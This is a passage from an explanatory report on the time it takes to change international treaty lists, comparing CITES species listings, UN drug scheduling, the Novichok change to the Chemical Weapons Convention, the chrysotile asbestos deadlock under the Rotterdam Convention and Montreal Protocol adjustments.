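For most species that have to wait, these eight months are a small part of the delay. Frank and Wilcove's 2019 study in *Science* measured the time from a Red List assessment to CITES protection. It covered 958 species that the Red List classed as Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered between 1994 and 2013, at least partly because of international trade. According to Faunalytics' *Threatened Species Often Wait Years For Legal Protection*, all of them would have been in the appendices by the 2013 or 2016 CoP if CITES had followed the Red List perfectly.

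Frank gives this breakdown in the University of Chicago's *Hundreds of threatened species still waiting for protection from international trade*:

| CITES status | Share of species | Time since Red List assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Protected after the assessment | 35% | About 10 years on average |
| Still unprotected | 28% | About 12 years on average so far |
| Protected before the assessment | 37% | No wait |

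The university's summary of the study gives slightly different shares. In that version, 62% of the species either waited up to 19 years or were still waiting after as many as 24, and CITES had protected 36% before the Red List assessed them. The average wait across the first two groups in the table was nearly eleven years. That understates the full wait, because it includes species that were still waiting.

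The delays were similar for the most threatened species, according to the University of Chicago. Heavy trade made more of a difference. Frank and Wilcove scored the harvest pressure on each species from 0 to 9, and CITES had listed 96% of the species that scored 9. Of those with lower scores, 30% to 40% had no protection, including many that people still harvested heavily.

In many cases, governments listed a species early because it resembles a threatened one and smugglers could pass off one as the other, or because they were listing its whole genus or family. Frank also suggests that governments may have had information that scientists lacked, and that the Red List had too few staff to assess every species promptly.

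For the other species, the study mostly measures recognition lag. The calendar explains only a small part of it. The last five CoPs were 38 months apart on average, so a species assessed at a random moment would wait about 19 months for the next filing deadline. Another eight months would pass before the listing took effect:

average wait with a prompt proposal = 19 + 8 = 27 months

Even a species that just missed the deadline before the longest recent gap between meetings, 43 months, would be protected after 51 months. The species that CITES protected late waited about 120 months on average, so most of that time must have passed without a proposal or after an unsuccessful one. The study does not separate the two, but the high success rate at CoP19 suggests that the lack of a proposal accounts for more of the delay.

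The dorcas gazelle, a small antelope of North Africa and the Sahel, was already classed as vulnerable in 2007, when two close relatives received a CITES trade ban and it did not. By 2022 both relatives had improved from endangered to vulnerable while the dorcas gazelle's status had not changed, and a researcher quoted by Emory University suggested extending the ban to it. Nine African governments proposed it for Appendix II in time for the June 2025 deadline. The listing took effect in March 2026, about eight months after that deadline but more than eighteen years after the ban that protected its relatives.

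### Were all of these species waiting for a listing?

Frank and Wilcove recommended that governments clear the backlog and work toward a nearly automatic path from the Red List to a CITES vote. Challender, Hoffmann and other specialists from the organization behind the Red List, the CITES secretariat and several universities objected in *Don't overlook CITES criteria* that the two lists have different purposes. The Red List measures the risk of extinction from any cause, while CITES has its own biological and trade criteria, which a species may fail if international trade is only a minor threat. Some of the 271 unprotected species may therefore not belong in the CITES appendices.

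Wilcove and Frank (2019) defended their recommendation in *Criteria for CITES species protection*, arguing that an automatic path would only make sure that governments did not overlook an assessment, and that the parties could still apply their own criteria afterwards. In *Challender et al. (2021) misinterpret the recommendations regarding an IUCN-CITES interface*, Frank and Wilcove (2022) called the CITES criteria opaque and noted that the treaty covers endangered species that "are or may be affected by trade", even if trade is not the main threat. Challender (2022) replied in *Accurate characterization of wildlife trade and policy instruments* that a listing should depend on evidence that it will help, since tighter regulation is not always the most cautious choice.

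The objection weakens the 28% figure more than the rest of the study. If a species does not qualify for CITES, leaving it unlisted is not a delay. But the parties eventually listed the 35% that waited about a decade, so they must have thought those species qualified. Some may have come under heavier pressure from trade while they waited, which would justify part of the wait, but the study cannot show how many.

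Several of the critics later produced their own count. Challender and colleagues started from 38,245 species that the Red List classed as threatened or near threatened, and judged 2,211 of them likely to be at risk from international trade. They had too little information to judge thousands of others. CITES covered 1,307 of the 2,211, or 59%. Of the 904 it did not cover, 370 were endangered or critically endangered. The uncovered share, 41%, is higher than Frank and Wilcove's 28%, but the two figures do not show a trend because the later study also included near-threatened species and used a different method. The later study did not measure how long any species had waited to be listed.

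The same paper calls the process of proposing species "far from systematic". Only parties can submit proposals, and the countries where a species lives usually do so. Some of these countries lack the money or the scientists to prepare one. Campaign groups help to write proposals, or draft their own and look for a government willing to submit them. Well-known animals attract support more easily than obscure ones. Carps, cichlids and tropical timber trees were among the largest groups that CITES had missed.

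Challender and colleagues also showed that a computer could sort species into likely and unlikely cases about as well as a person. They suggested that the CITES scientific committees could use the results to check species against the criteria and recommend proposals. This is close to what Frank and Wilcove wanted, but with expert judgment between the Red List and the vote.

The parties have begun to consider such a system. At CoP19, in 2022, they asked the scientific committees to look at ways of telling governments which species might need trade controls. A paper on CITES's website, prepared for the Standing Committee's 2023 meeting, presented the new method as a way to find at-risk species that the treaty does not yet cover. The parties adopted another decision on the subject at the end of the Samarkand meeting, CITES's *Identifying information on species that may or may not be at risk*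 (2025). Under the treaty, a government must still sponsor each proposal.

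## How long does it take to put a drug under international control?

In March 2026 the United Nations added three synthetic drugs to its treaty lists. Two of the listings became binding about nine months after officials announced a review, and the third after about fifteen months. These times are much shorter than the Stockholm Convention's median of 65 months and closer to the eight months of CITES. But laboratories had reported all three drugs well before the review, one of them as early as 2015, and new drugs reach the market far faster than governments list them.

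### From notification to vote

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 covers drugs such as opioids, cocaine and cannabis. The Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971 covers drugs such as LSD and amphetamine. Each treaty has four lists, called schedules, with different levels of control. The division between the treaties is not very logical. Cannabis falls under the 1961 convention but its main active ingredient, THC, falls under the 1971 one, as Hallam, Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma (2014) point out in *Scheduling in the international drug control system*. Listings under the 1971 convention take effect six months later than those under the 1961 one.

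A treaty member or the World Health Organization (WHO) starts the process by notifying the UN Secretary-General. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence (ECDD) carries out a "critical review" of the drug's chemistry, toxicity, medical uses, potential for dependence and illegal trade. For a listing under the 1961 convention, WHO must find either that the drug is open to similar abuse and has similar ill effects to a listed drug, or that it can be converted into one. The 1971 convention also requires evidence that people are abusing the drug, or are likely to, on a scale that creates a public health and social problem.

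The ECDD can review a drug on its own initiative if it learns that the drug is made secretly, endangers public health and has no recognized medical use. The reviews of the three drugs from March 2026 began this way. Under the Stockholm Convention and CITES, by contrast, the listing process starts only when a government makes a proposal.

WHO sends its recommendation to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs (CND), a group of 53 states that votes on listings each March. The CND must accept WHO's medical and scientific findings, but it can reject the recommendation for social, administrative or other reasons. Under the 1971 convention, it can also choose a different schedule from the one WHO recommended.

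In 2007 the CND agreed by consensus not to vote on a WHO recommendation to loosen controls on dronabinol, a form of THC that doctors use to treat nausea in cancer and AIDS patients. The United States feared that looser controls would send the wrong signal about cannabis. According to Hallam and colleagues, states cannot appeal against such a decision.

### When a listing becomes binding

The rules below come from the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1975) and the Centre for International Law's *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971), except for the required voting majorities, which the CND's chair explained before the 2026 votes.

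| | 1961 convention | 1971 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed in the CND | More than half of members present and voting | Two-thirds of all members (36) |
| Listing takes effect | When a state receives the notice | 180 days after the notice |
| Opt-out | None | Partial, in exceptional circumstances |
| Time to request a review of the decision | 90 days | 180 days |
| Provisional control | The CND can order it | Each state considers it |

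The 1961 rule is unusually strict because a simple majority of the CND can bind every party to the treaty, including those without a seat, on the day the notice arrives. A party can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision, but the listing stays in force during the review.

A party to the 1971 convention can declare within the 180 days that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls. It must give its reasons and still apply a minimum set. For a drug newly added to Schedule II, that minimum includes licenses for manufacture and trade, medical prescriptions, import and export controls, statistical reports and penalties for violations. A party to the Stockholm Convention that objects to a listing can opt out of it entirely.

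Even under the 1961 rule, domestic law doesn't change immediately. In March 2025 the CND listed four nitazenes, a family of synthetic opioids that are often stronger than fentanyl, and the listings took effect on 9 June. The permanent American order for two of the four took effect seven and a half months later, on 22 January 2026, according to FR Tracker, a website that follows US federal regulations.

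### The three drugs listed in March 2026

Investigators have found two nitazenes, N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene and N-desethyl etonitazene, in fake medicines. MDMB-FUBINACA is a synthetic cannabinoid, a laboratory-made drug that acts on the same brain receptors as THC. Sellers spray it onto herbs or put it in vaping liquids.

Since 2013, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) has run an early warning system for new psychoactive substances (NPS), which are drugs that the two conventions do not control but that may endanger public health. Laboratories and governments report what they find, and WHO uses the data to choose drugs for review. The dates below come mainly from UNODC's *World Health Organization recommends three NPS for scheduling* (2026) and *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026).

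| Step | N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene | N-desethyl etonitazene | MDMB-FUBINACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report to UNODC | 2023 or 2024 | 2021 | 2015 |
| Review announced | 18 August 2025 | 18 August 2025 | 18 August 2025 |
| ECDD meeting | 20–22 October 2025 | 20–22 October 2025 | 20–22 October 2025 |
| WHO recommendation | 27 November 2025 | 27 November 2025 | 27 November 2025 |
| CND vote | 10 March 2026 | 10 March 2026 | 10 March 2026 |
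| Notice to states | 29 May 2026 | 29 May 2026 | 29 May 2026 |
| Legal effect | 29 May 2026 | 29 May 2026 | 25 November 2026 |

In January 2026, UNODC listed 2024 as the year N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene was first reported, but in June it listed 2023. UNODC gives only the year of a first report, so intervals measured from first reports are ranges.

| Interval | N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene | N-desethyl etonitazene | MDMB-FUBINACA |
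|---|---|---|---|
| First report to ECDD meeting | 0.8–2.8 years | 3.8–4.8 years | 9.8–10.8 years |
| ECDD meeting to vote | 141 days | 141 days | 141 days |
| Vote to notice | 80 days | 80 days | 80 days |
| Notice to legal effect | 0 days | 0 days | 180 days |
| First report to legal effect | 1.4–3.4 years | 4.4–5.4 years | 10.9–11.9 years |

The listing lag is harder to define here than for a Stockholm chemical, because WHO wrote to the Secretary-General only after its committee had finished the review. Counting from that letter would leave out the scientific work. The August announcement, 63 days before the ECDD met, is the closest equivalent to a nomination:

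nitazenes: 63 + 141 + 80 = 284 days, or about 9 months

MDMB-FUBINACA: 63 + 141 + 80 + 180 = 464 days, or about 15 months

WHO must have begun choosing drugs before August, so the true figures are somewhat higher.

More than a quarter of the nitazenes' 284 days passed between the vote and the notice. The delay was similar the year before. The CND voted in the second week of March 2025, and the Secretary-General sent the notice on 9 June, according to UNODC's *CND decision on international control of four nitazenes enters into force* (2025). Neither convention sets a deadline for the notice, so sending it sooner could shorten this delay without any change to the treaties.

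MDMB-FUBINACA was rare for most of the eleven years, so the delay was less serious than its length suggests. Four countries reported the drug in 2023, and 17 did in 2024. WHO linked the increase to a simpler, one-step way of making it from chemicals that are easy to buy. Measured from 2024, the listing took two to three years to become binding.

Hexahydrocannabinol (HHC), a cannabis-like drug sold in gummies and vapes, spread widely before it came under international control. It emerged in 2022, when 23 European countries and territories reported it. By the time its listing took effect in December 2025, 56 countries and territories across all continents had reported it, according to UNODC's *CND decision on international control of hexahydrocannabinol (HHC) and carisoprodol* (2025).

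All three decisions in 2026 were easy. According to the United Nations transcript, no one voted against any of them, and only Qatar abstained, on the first. The drugs have no approved medical use, so no legal industry asked for exemptions as companies do under the Stockholm Convention. Ghana's delegate said that its authorities had never detected the drugs in the country and expected no economic or administrative consequences. In FDA's *International Drug Scheduling* (2026), the American government gave the public six days to comment, from 27 February to 5 March, which would hardly be enough for a product with many legitimate users.

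Coca leaf, which does have such users, took longer. A government asked for a review in 2023, and the ECDD finished it in October 2025. The ECDD found no serious public health risk from traditional chewing or coca tea, but recommended keeping the leaf in Schedule I of the 1961 convention because the leaf is so easy to turn into cocaine. The CND did not need to vote because WHO proposed no change (WHO, 2026).

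### Mephedrone

Mephedrone, a stimulant with effects similar to those of ecstasy, was on the European market by about 2008. Shops and websites sold it openly, sometimes as bath salts. The EU put it under control in December 2010, according to *25 years of the EU Early Warning System*, a timeline by the EU's drugs agency (EUDA). The United States temporarily banned it in 2011.

The CND added mephedrone to Schedule II of the 1971 convention in March 2015. Under the 180-day rule, the listing could not take effect before September 2015, about seven years after the drug reached the market and nearly five years after the EU acted.

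Most of that time passed before anyone asked for an international listing. The United Kingdom raised mephedrone at the CND's 2014 meeting, about eighteen months before the listing could take effect. That is only about three months longer than MDMB-FUBINACA took.

A lack of money at WHO caused part of the earlier delay. The ECDD is supposed to meet at least every second year, but Hallam and colleagues report that it did not meet between 2006 and 2012, so it could not have reviewed mephedrone during the drug's first years on the market, even if a government had asked. Some states at the CND criticized WHO for the missed meetings, apparently unaware that it could not afford them. The committee now meets every October, in time for the March vote. Regular meetings probably explain much of why the drugs listed in 2026 took less time than mephedrone, though three drugs from one year are too few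 to measure the improvement.

### Provisional control

Both conventions provide for provisional controls while a review is under way. Under the 1961 convention, parties must consider applying the Schedule I controls to a newly notified drug, and the CND can require them to do so until it makes its final decision. Under the 1971 convention, parties must "examine" the possibility of provisional control if the evidence suggests that the drug belongs in Schedule I or II, but the CND cannot require them to impose it.

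The United Kingdom invoked the 1971 provision for mephedrone in 2014, citing widespread use and the success of its own ban. According to Hallam and colleagues, this was the first time anyone had invoked provisional control under the drug conventions. Other countries could decide for themselves whether to act.

Ten years later, provisional control was still largely an idea. At a CND discussion in 2024, a lawyer suggested exploring it for new synthetic drugs and noted that the treaties give few details on how to apply it, according to notes in CND Blog's *CND Intersessional* (2024). The lawyer estimated that the normal process takes "several months to a year" at best from identifying a drug to the vote. N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene, the fastest of the three drugs in 2026, took at least fourteen months.

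The time a provisional order saves depends on when the notification arrives. If a state notifies the Secretary-General of a new opioid in January, the CND could order provisional control in March. The normal route would require an ECDD review in October and a vote the following March, so the order would save a year. If the state sends the notification in August and the ECDD can review the drug that October, the normal vote comes the next March. Provisional control would then save time only if the CND decided before March, for example at its reconvened session in December.

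The main objection is that provisional control comes before the scientific review. Hallam and colleagues warn that governments may act out of "regulatory panic" and restrict a drug that patients need. Their main example is ketamine, a recreational drug that is also often the only anesthetic available in poorer countries. In the ECDD's survey, 70 of 74 countries reported using it as a medicine. The committee found too little evidence to justify listing ketamine in 2006. In 2012 it again advised against listing, and members discussed the risk that patients would lose access to emergency surgery. Several governments kept pressing for control. If the CND could impose provisional control on such a drug, it could cut off supplies before WHO could object.

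This objection is much weaker for a drug with no medical use. A mistaken ban on a nitazene would mainly inconvenience researchers. The CND's decision to list mephedrone a year later supported the British request, but one case can't show how often early bans would turn out to be justified. At the 2024 discussion, the American delegation argued that permanent listings should continue to give scientific evidence full weight, and that provisional or national measures could control a drug while the evidence is gathered.

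### Faster routes in the EU and the United States

The EU's procedure for banning a new drug used to take two years. Since November 2018 it has had shorter deadlines, which Varì, Mannocchi and colleagues (2020) set out in *New Psychoactive Substances*:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| European Commission requests a risk assessment after the drugs agency's first report | 2 weeks |
| Agency completes the assessment | 6 weeks |
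| Parliament and Council can object to the proposed ban | 2 months |
| Member states put the ban into national law | 6 months |

Together these limits come to about ten months. The total leaves out the agency's first report and the time the European Commission needs to draft the ban. The last step alone used to take up to twelve months. On paper, the EU procedure takes about as long as the nine months the UN's took for the nitazenes in 2026, but only the EU figure includes the change in national law.

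In 2013 the European Commission proposed a faster measure, a one-year ban on consumer sales that could start within weeks if a drug posed an immediate risk. Industrial and scientific users would have kept access during the assessment. The proposals stalled for about two years in a dispute over their legal basis, and the rules that took effect in 2018 do not include such a temporary ban.

Some national governments can act on their own within weeks. Under the US Controlled Substances Act, the government can temporarily put a drug in Schedule I to avoid an "imminent hazard" to public safety, after giving 30 days' public notice. The order lasts two years, and the government can extend it by one year while it works on a permanent listing. An order on five sedatives began on 26 July 2023, and the government extended it to 26 July 2026, according to Scitegrity's *DEA updates March 2026* (2026).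 The government made the controls permanent during that extra year.

The UN often lists a drug after major countries have already banned it. All three drugs in the March 2026 vote were already in the strictest American schedule. China's delegate said after the vote that China already controlled nitazenes and synthetic cannabinoids as whole classes. An international listing mainly extends the ban to countries that have not acted, some of which depend on the UN for scientific assessment. Until a drug is listed, national lists differ, which makes it harder for police and customs officers in different countries to work together.

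### How quickly new drugs replace banned ones

UNODC had recorded 1,300 new psychoactive substances by March 2025 (UNODC, *Five NPS and one medicine "scheduled" at the 68th Session*, 2025) and 1,444 a year later (UNODC, *Three NPS placed under international control at the 69th Session*, 2026). It added 144 substances in that year, while the March 2026 meeting listed three, or one for every 48 added. Some of the 144 may be late reports of older discoveries. In August 2026, UNODC (2026) counted 110 substances first reported in 2025 and 2026, but that figure is still preliminary.

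The ratio makes the gap look more alarming than it is, because many new drugs disappear by themselves. According to UNODC, a new substance lasts less than two years on average in a national market. Of the 1,525 on record in August 2026, laboratories and governments had reported only 698 in the latest period. WHO tries to pick the most harmful, widespread and persistent drugs, and listing every substance would waste much of its effort. Still, N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene took between 1.4 and 3.4 years to go from first report to binding control. At that speed, an average new drug would be gone from many national markets before its listing took effect or soon after.

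Even among opioids, where a single dose can kill, the CND has listed only a minority. Between 2015 and late 2022, it controlled 20 of the 121 synthetic opioids on record, according to UNODC's *World Health Organization recommends seven NPS for scheduling* (2022). Fourteen of the 20 were chemical relatives of fentanyl. By then nitazenes were spreading, and three of the four opioids that WHO recommended for listing in December 2022 were nitazenes. UNODC had received reports of 34 nitazenes by February 2026, and the CND had controlled twelve of them after its March 2026 vote.

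Another family of opioids, the orphines, is now emerging after the nitazenes. Brorphine was the first to reach UNODC's early warning system, in 2019, and the CND listed it in 2022. Nine more orphines appeared in 2024 and 2025, according to UNODC's *Increasing nitazene and orphine analogues (synthetic opioids)* (2026). Test strips for fentanyl and nitazenes do not detect orphines, so users who check their drugs may wrongly believe the drugs are safe.

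China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025, and UNODC reports that detections of orphines increased afterwards. The timing is consistent with producers switching to drugs outside the ban. But cychlorphine, the most common orphine, had been spreading since 2024, especially in North America, so the ban may have sped up a shift that had already begun.

Mephedrone also has successors. One, 3-MMC, differs from it only in the position of one small group of atoms. The EU's drugs agency assessed the risks of 3-MMC in 2021, and WHO recommended an international listing in December 2022, more than seven years after the CND had listed mephedrone. The European Commission's 2011 review of the EU system had already found that the procedure dealt with one drug at a time and that similar drugs quickly replaced those under control.

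It is hard to say how much of this turnover the bans cause, since unlisted drugs also come and go. At the 2024 CND discussion, the American delegation said that criminal activity involving a drug falls after a listing, but that the listing may not be the only reason. A speaker for the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the treaties, said that listings may encourage criminals to develop stronger drugs.

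Class-wide bans make it harder to escape control with a small chemical change. Germany, Italy and several other European countries have extended their drug laws to defined groups of substances, and since 2018 the EU can assess several similar drugs in one report. In 2012 the Netherlands refused to ban groups because some of the compounds might be useful as medicines. A class-wide ban also doesn't cover drugs from other families, so China's nitazene ban didn't apply to the orphines.

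The ECDD was due to review cychlorphine and another orphine on 19 to 22 October 2026, according to UNODC's *Five new psychoactive substances and two medicines under review* (2026). Laboratories had by then linked cychlorphine to at least 78 fatal overdoses. Based on the last two years, the ban would take effect around the end of May or early June 2027 if WHO recommends a listing and the CND agrees in March.

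## What are the fastest and slowest changes to treaty lists?

The United Nations can put a person on a sanctions list in about two weeks. The parties to the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, first considered listing chrysotile asbestos in 2006 and still haven't done it. The Stockholm median of 65 months and the CITES figure of eight months fall between these extremes. The extreme cases make it easier to separate the time a procedure requires from the time governments spend disagreeing. An objection delays a listing by decades instead of months when other states can't overrule it.

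### The Novichok nerve agents

The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury that June led to a death. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, confirmed the identity of the poison. It was not on the treaty's schedules, which had not changed since the treaty took effect in 1997.

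An ordinary amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention is very hard to pass. A majority of all member states must vote for it, none may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. *Article XV* sets out a simplified procedure, with fixed time limits, for changes to the schedules. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands used this procedure on 16 October 2018 to propose adding two families of Novichok agents. The dates in the table come from the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

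| Step | Time limit | Novichok proposal | Days since proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW's Director-General evaluates the proposal | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018 | 59 |
| Executive Council makes a recommendation | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019 | 90 |
| Any state can object | 90 days from the recommendation | One state objected | |
| Full Conference decides, if a state has objected | Next session | 27 November 2019 | 407 |
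| Director-General notifies states | None | 10 December 2019 | 420 |
| Change takes effect | 180 days from notice | 7 June 2020 | 600 |

Without the objection, and with prompt notice, the listing would have taken

90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days

The actual listing lag was 600 days, so the objection delayed the listing by about eight months. The objection moved the decision to the next annual session but could not block the proposal, because the Conference can adopt a change by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. The OPCW's decision doesn't name the state that objected.

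Russia had submitted a rival proposal on 29 November 2018. The Executive Council considered it in February 2019, and a state objected to the outcome of that meeting too (OPCW, *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). Russia then consulted the three Western sponsors and submitted a modified text in September. The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on the same day in November. The two overlapped, but Russia's text added another compound and a group of carbamates, a different type of nerve agent.

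Some of the eight months therefore went into settling a real dispute. At least two were spent waiting, because the modified Russian text was ready in September and the Conference didn't meet until late November. The states also kept the default period of 180 days at the end, although the Council can recommend a different period and the Conference can decide on one.

The wait did less harm than a similar delay would do under the Stockholm Convention, where a chemical may remain legal until the parties list it. The Chemical Weapons Convention already bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so the Salisbury attack was illegal even before the listing. The convention's schedules identify the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Under the treaty, they do not define what a chemical weapon is.

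States took much longer to propose the listing than to complete it. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the Soviet program, disclosed its existence in the Russian press in 1992. States proposed a listing 26 years later, seven months after the Salisbury attack. The attack seems to have shortened the total delay more than any feature of the procedure did.

### Chrysotile asbestos

The Rotterdam Convention requires "prior informed consent" for trade in listed chemicals but does not ban them. Importing countries receive information about a chemical's risks and decide whether to accept it, and exporters must respect that decision. These duties are lighter than a Stockholm ban, yet some Rotterdam listings have been much harder to agree on.

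Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a carcinogen used mainly in cement products. An interim committee recommended listing it in 2002, along with four other forms of asbestos. Governments accepted the other four the next year, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–13 October 2006* (2006). Chrysotile was the only form that companies still mined and traded on a large scale.

| Date | What happened to chrysotile |
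|---|---|
| February 2002 | Interim committee recommends all five forms of asbestos |
| November 2003 | Governments add the other four forms and defer chrysotile |
| September 2004 | Governments again fail to agree |
| February 2005 | The treaty's permanent review committee recommends listing |
| October 2006 | The COP agrees that chrysotile meets the criteria but can't agree to list it |
| 2008 to 2023 | Eight more COPs fail to agree |
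| May 2025 | Six parties oppose listing, and the COP defers it again |

The Rotterdam Convention's 2025 COP was the tenth to consider chrysotile asbestos without listing it, and the next chance to list it is in April 2027. The Convention's *Chrysotile asbestos* gives the dates from 2005 to 2023, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025) gives the 2025 result.

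Delegates did argue about the science in 2006. Russia, India, Iran, Ukraine, Kyrgyzstan and Peru wanted to wait for more data and a full World Health Organization report before listing chrysotile. Canada, which then mined and exported chrysotile, opposed listing it and argued that the COP was there to make policy decisions. A compromise suggested by New Zealand also failed. It would have listed chrysotile at once but delayed the legal effect until governments had dealt with the remaining concerns.

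Since then, the dispute has had little to do with whether chrysotile meets the criteria. Delegates who supported listing complained in the *Declaration on Chrysotile Asbestos* (2011) that a small number of parties had blocked it for reasons unrelated to the criteria. The International Chrysotile Association, an industry group, still disputes the danger, arguing that the body clears chrysotile more easily than other asbestos, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*. Arthur Frank, a public health scientist at Drexel University, replied that fibers that leave the lungs quickly may still remain elsewhere in the body.

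Canada dropped its opposition in 2012, but the outcome did not change. Under a consensus rule, supporters have to win over every opponent, and any party can start to object.

Other chemicals on the same treaty's agenda show that little of this delay comes from procedure. No one blocked terbufos, a pesticide, at the May 2023 COP, and its listing took effect for all parties that October, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 May 2023* (2023). Two other pesticides, carbosulfan and certain concentrated formulations of fenthion, waited about ten years before the parties listed them in 2025. The Bulletin reports that countries using these two had been blocking them, while producer countries are blocking nearly all of the eight chemicals still waiting. Producers hold out longer, possibly because they may lose an export market, while users can switch to a substitute.

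On 4 May 2025 the Stockholm COP agreed to eliminate the pesticide chlorpyrifos, with exemptions. Four days later, at the same venue, Rotterdam parties failed to agree even to share information about its trade. Russia opposed the Rotterdam listing, saying that chlorpyrifos did not meet the criteria. It may also have mattered that a Rotterdam listing would have bound Russia automatically, whereas Russia can stay out of the Stockholm ban as an opt-in party.

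### Attempts to end the Rotterdam deadlock

According to the Rotterdam Convention's secretariat, adding a chemical requires consensus, but parties can amend the treaty itself by a three-quarters vote as a last resort. Reformers have therefore tried to amend the treaty to get around the consensus rule for listings.

In 2016, twelve African countries proposed allowing listings by a three-quarters majority. The COP discussed the proposal in 2017 but did not finish, and the sponsors withdrew it in 2019, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Proposed amendments*. A second group, led by Switzerland and Australia, proposed a separate list, Annex VIII, for chemicals that the expert committee had recommended but the COP could not agree on. Parties could have added chemicals to this list by a three-quarters vote, and it would have applied only to parties that had ratified the reform.

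The COP voted on Annex VIII on 12 May 2023. Opponents said it would create two confusing parallel systems, and China argued that it amounted to changing the listing rule, and that such a change required consensus. Russia appealed twice against holding the vote and lost both times. In the secret ballot, 92 of the 132 parties voting supported the reform (just under 70%), short of the 99 it needed.

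India pointed out that the forty countries on the losing side represented more than half the world's population. This is a serious argument for consensus, because when each country has one vote, governments representing a minority of people can outvote those representing the majority. But it doesn't justify the existing rule very well, because that rule lets a single small country block everyone else.

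Even a successful vote would not have sped up listings right away. Three-quarters of the parties would first have had to ratify the reform, according to a brochure from the Rotterdam Convention (2023). With today's 167 parties, that means 126 ratifications. Another COP would then have had to vote on each chemical.

At the 2025 COP, the parties again disagreed about what the problem was. Brazil wanted a permanent committee on the treaty's effectiveness and a review of how the expert committee works, arguing that the experts were recommending chemicals based on poor national decisions. Others replied that the expert committee was doing its job and that the problem was a few parties blocking its recommendations. Kazakhstan proposed dropping an item from the agenda if three ordinary meetings failed to resolve it, which could have ended the chrysotile case without a listing, but later withdrew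 the proposal. The parties settled for extra training for committee members and more information on how the list affects trade.

Some opposition to listing comes from its effects outside the treaty. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization treats pesticides on the Rotterdam list as highly hazardous, and Argentina and others say private certifiers treat a listing as a ban, which hurts farmers who export. Observers at the 2025 meeting disputed this because major certifiers had already classed the chemicals whose listing was blocked as hazardous. If the observers are right, blocking a listing protects exports less than opponents of listing believe.

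The expert committee had 14 more candidates on its agenda for September 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Chemical Review Committee (CRC-22)*. Thirteen were pesticides, the group that accounts for almost all of the blocked listings.

### Adjustments and amendments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on a substance it already covers, but they need an amendment to add a new substance.

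Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol*, the secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties must first seek consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other parties voting. The decision binds every party six months after the depositary sends it out, unless the parties choose another date, according to the text in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. Parties do not have to ratify the adjustment and cannot opt out of it.

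Most of the adjustments that parties adopted in Vienna on 7 December 1995 took effect 242 days later, on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Another set, adopted in Quito on 9 November 2018, took effect after 224 days, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2023). Adding the six months' notice before the meeting gives a minimum listing lag of 13 to 14 months.

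In 2007 the parties used an adjustment to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a family of refrigerants, by about ten years. But an adjustment can't add a substance to the treaty.

Manufacturers adopted HFCs to replace ozone-depleting refrigerants. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controls on them in spring 2009. The parties adopted the controls on 15 October 2016, and they took effect on 1 January 2019, according to the UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024). The listing lag, from proposal to effect, was about 116 months, of which roughly 89 passed before the parties agreed.

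India, China and several Gulf states resisted for much of that time. They questioned whether a treaty on ozone should control gases that only affect the climate, and worried about what substitutes would cost and how well they would work in hot countries. The final deal gave them later deadlines. Richer countries had to start cutting HFCs in 2019, most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024, and India and some of the hottest countries have until 2028 to do so.

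The amendment needed twenty ratifications and reached that number in November 2017, more than a year before the start date set in its text, so ratification did not delay it. However, it binds only states that ratify it. It took effect for China in September 2021 and for the United States in January 2023, whereas an adjustment adopted in Quito bound both from June 2019.

The parties could have adopted the Kigali Amendment by a two-thirds vote years earlier, but they had little reason to, because an outvoted producer could have declined to ratify it. Majority voting speeds up a listing only if the losing side has to follow the result. Now that the protocol covers HFCs, the parties can tighten the limits on them by adjustment.

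Some of the gap between 14 months and nearly ten years would remain even if both changes followed the same procedure, because their subject matter also differs. An adjustment usually speeds up a phase-out that industry already expects, whereas the Kigali Amendment brought a new group of products under control.

### UN sanctions lists

The Security Council's sanctions lists are a useful comparison because a central body can add a name and bind every state almost at once. They are not treaty annexes in the strict sense, since the Council creates them by resolution, but the UN Charter obliges member states to apply them.

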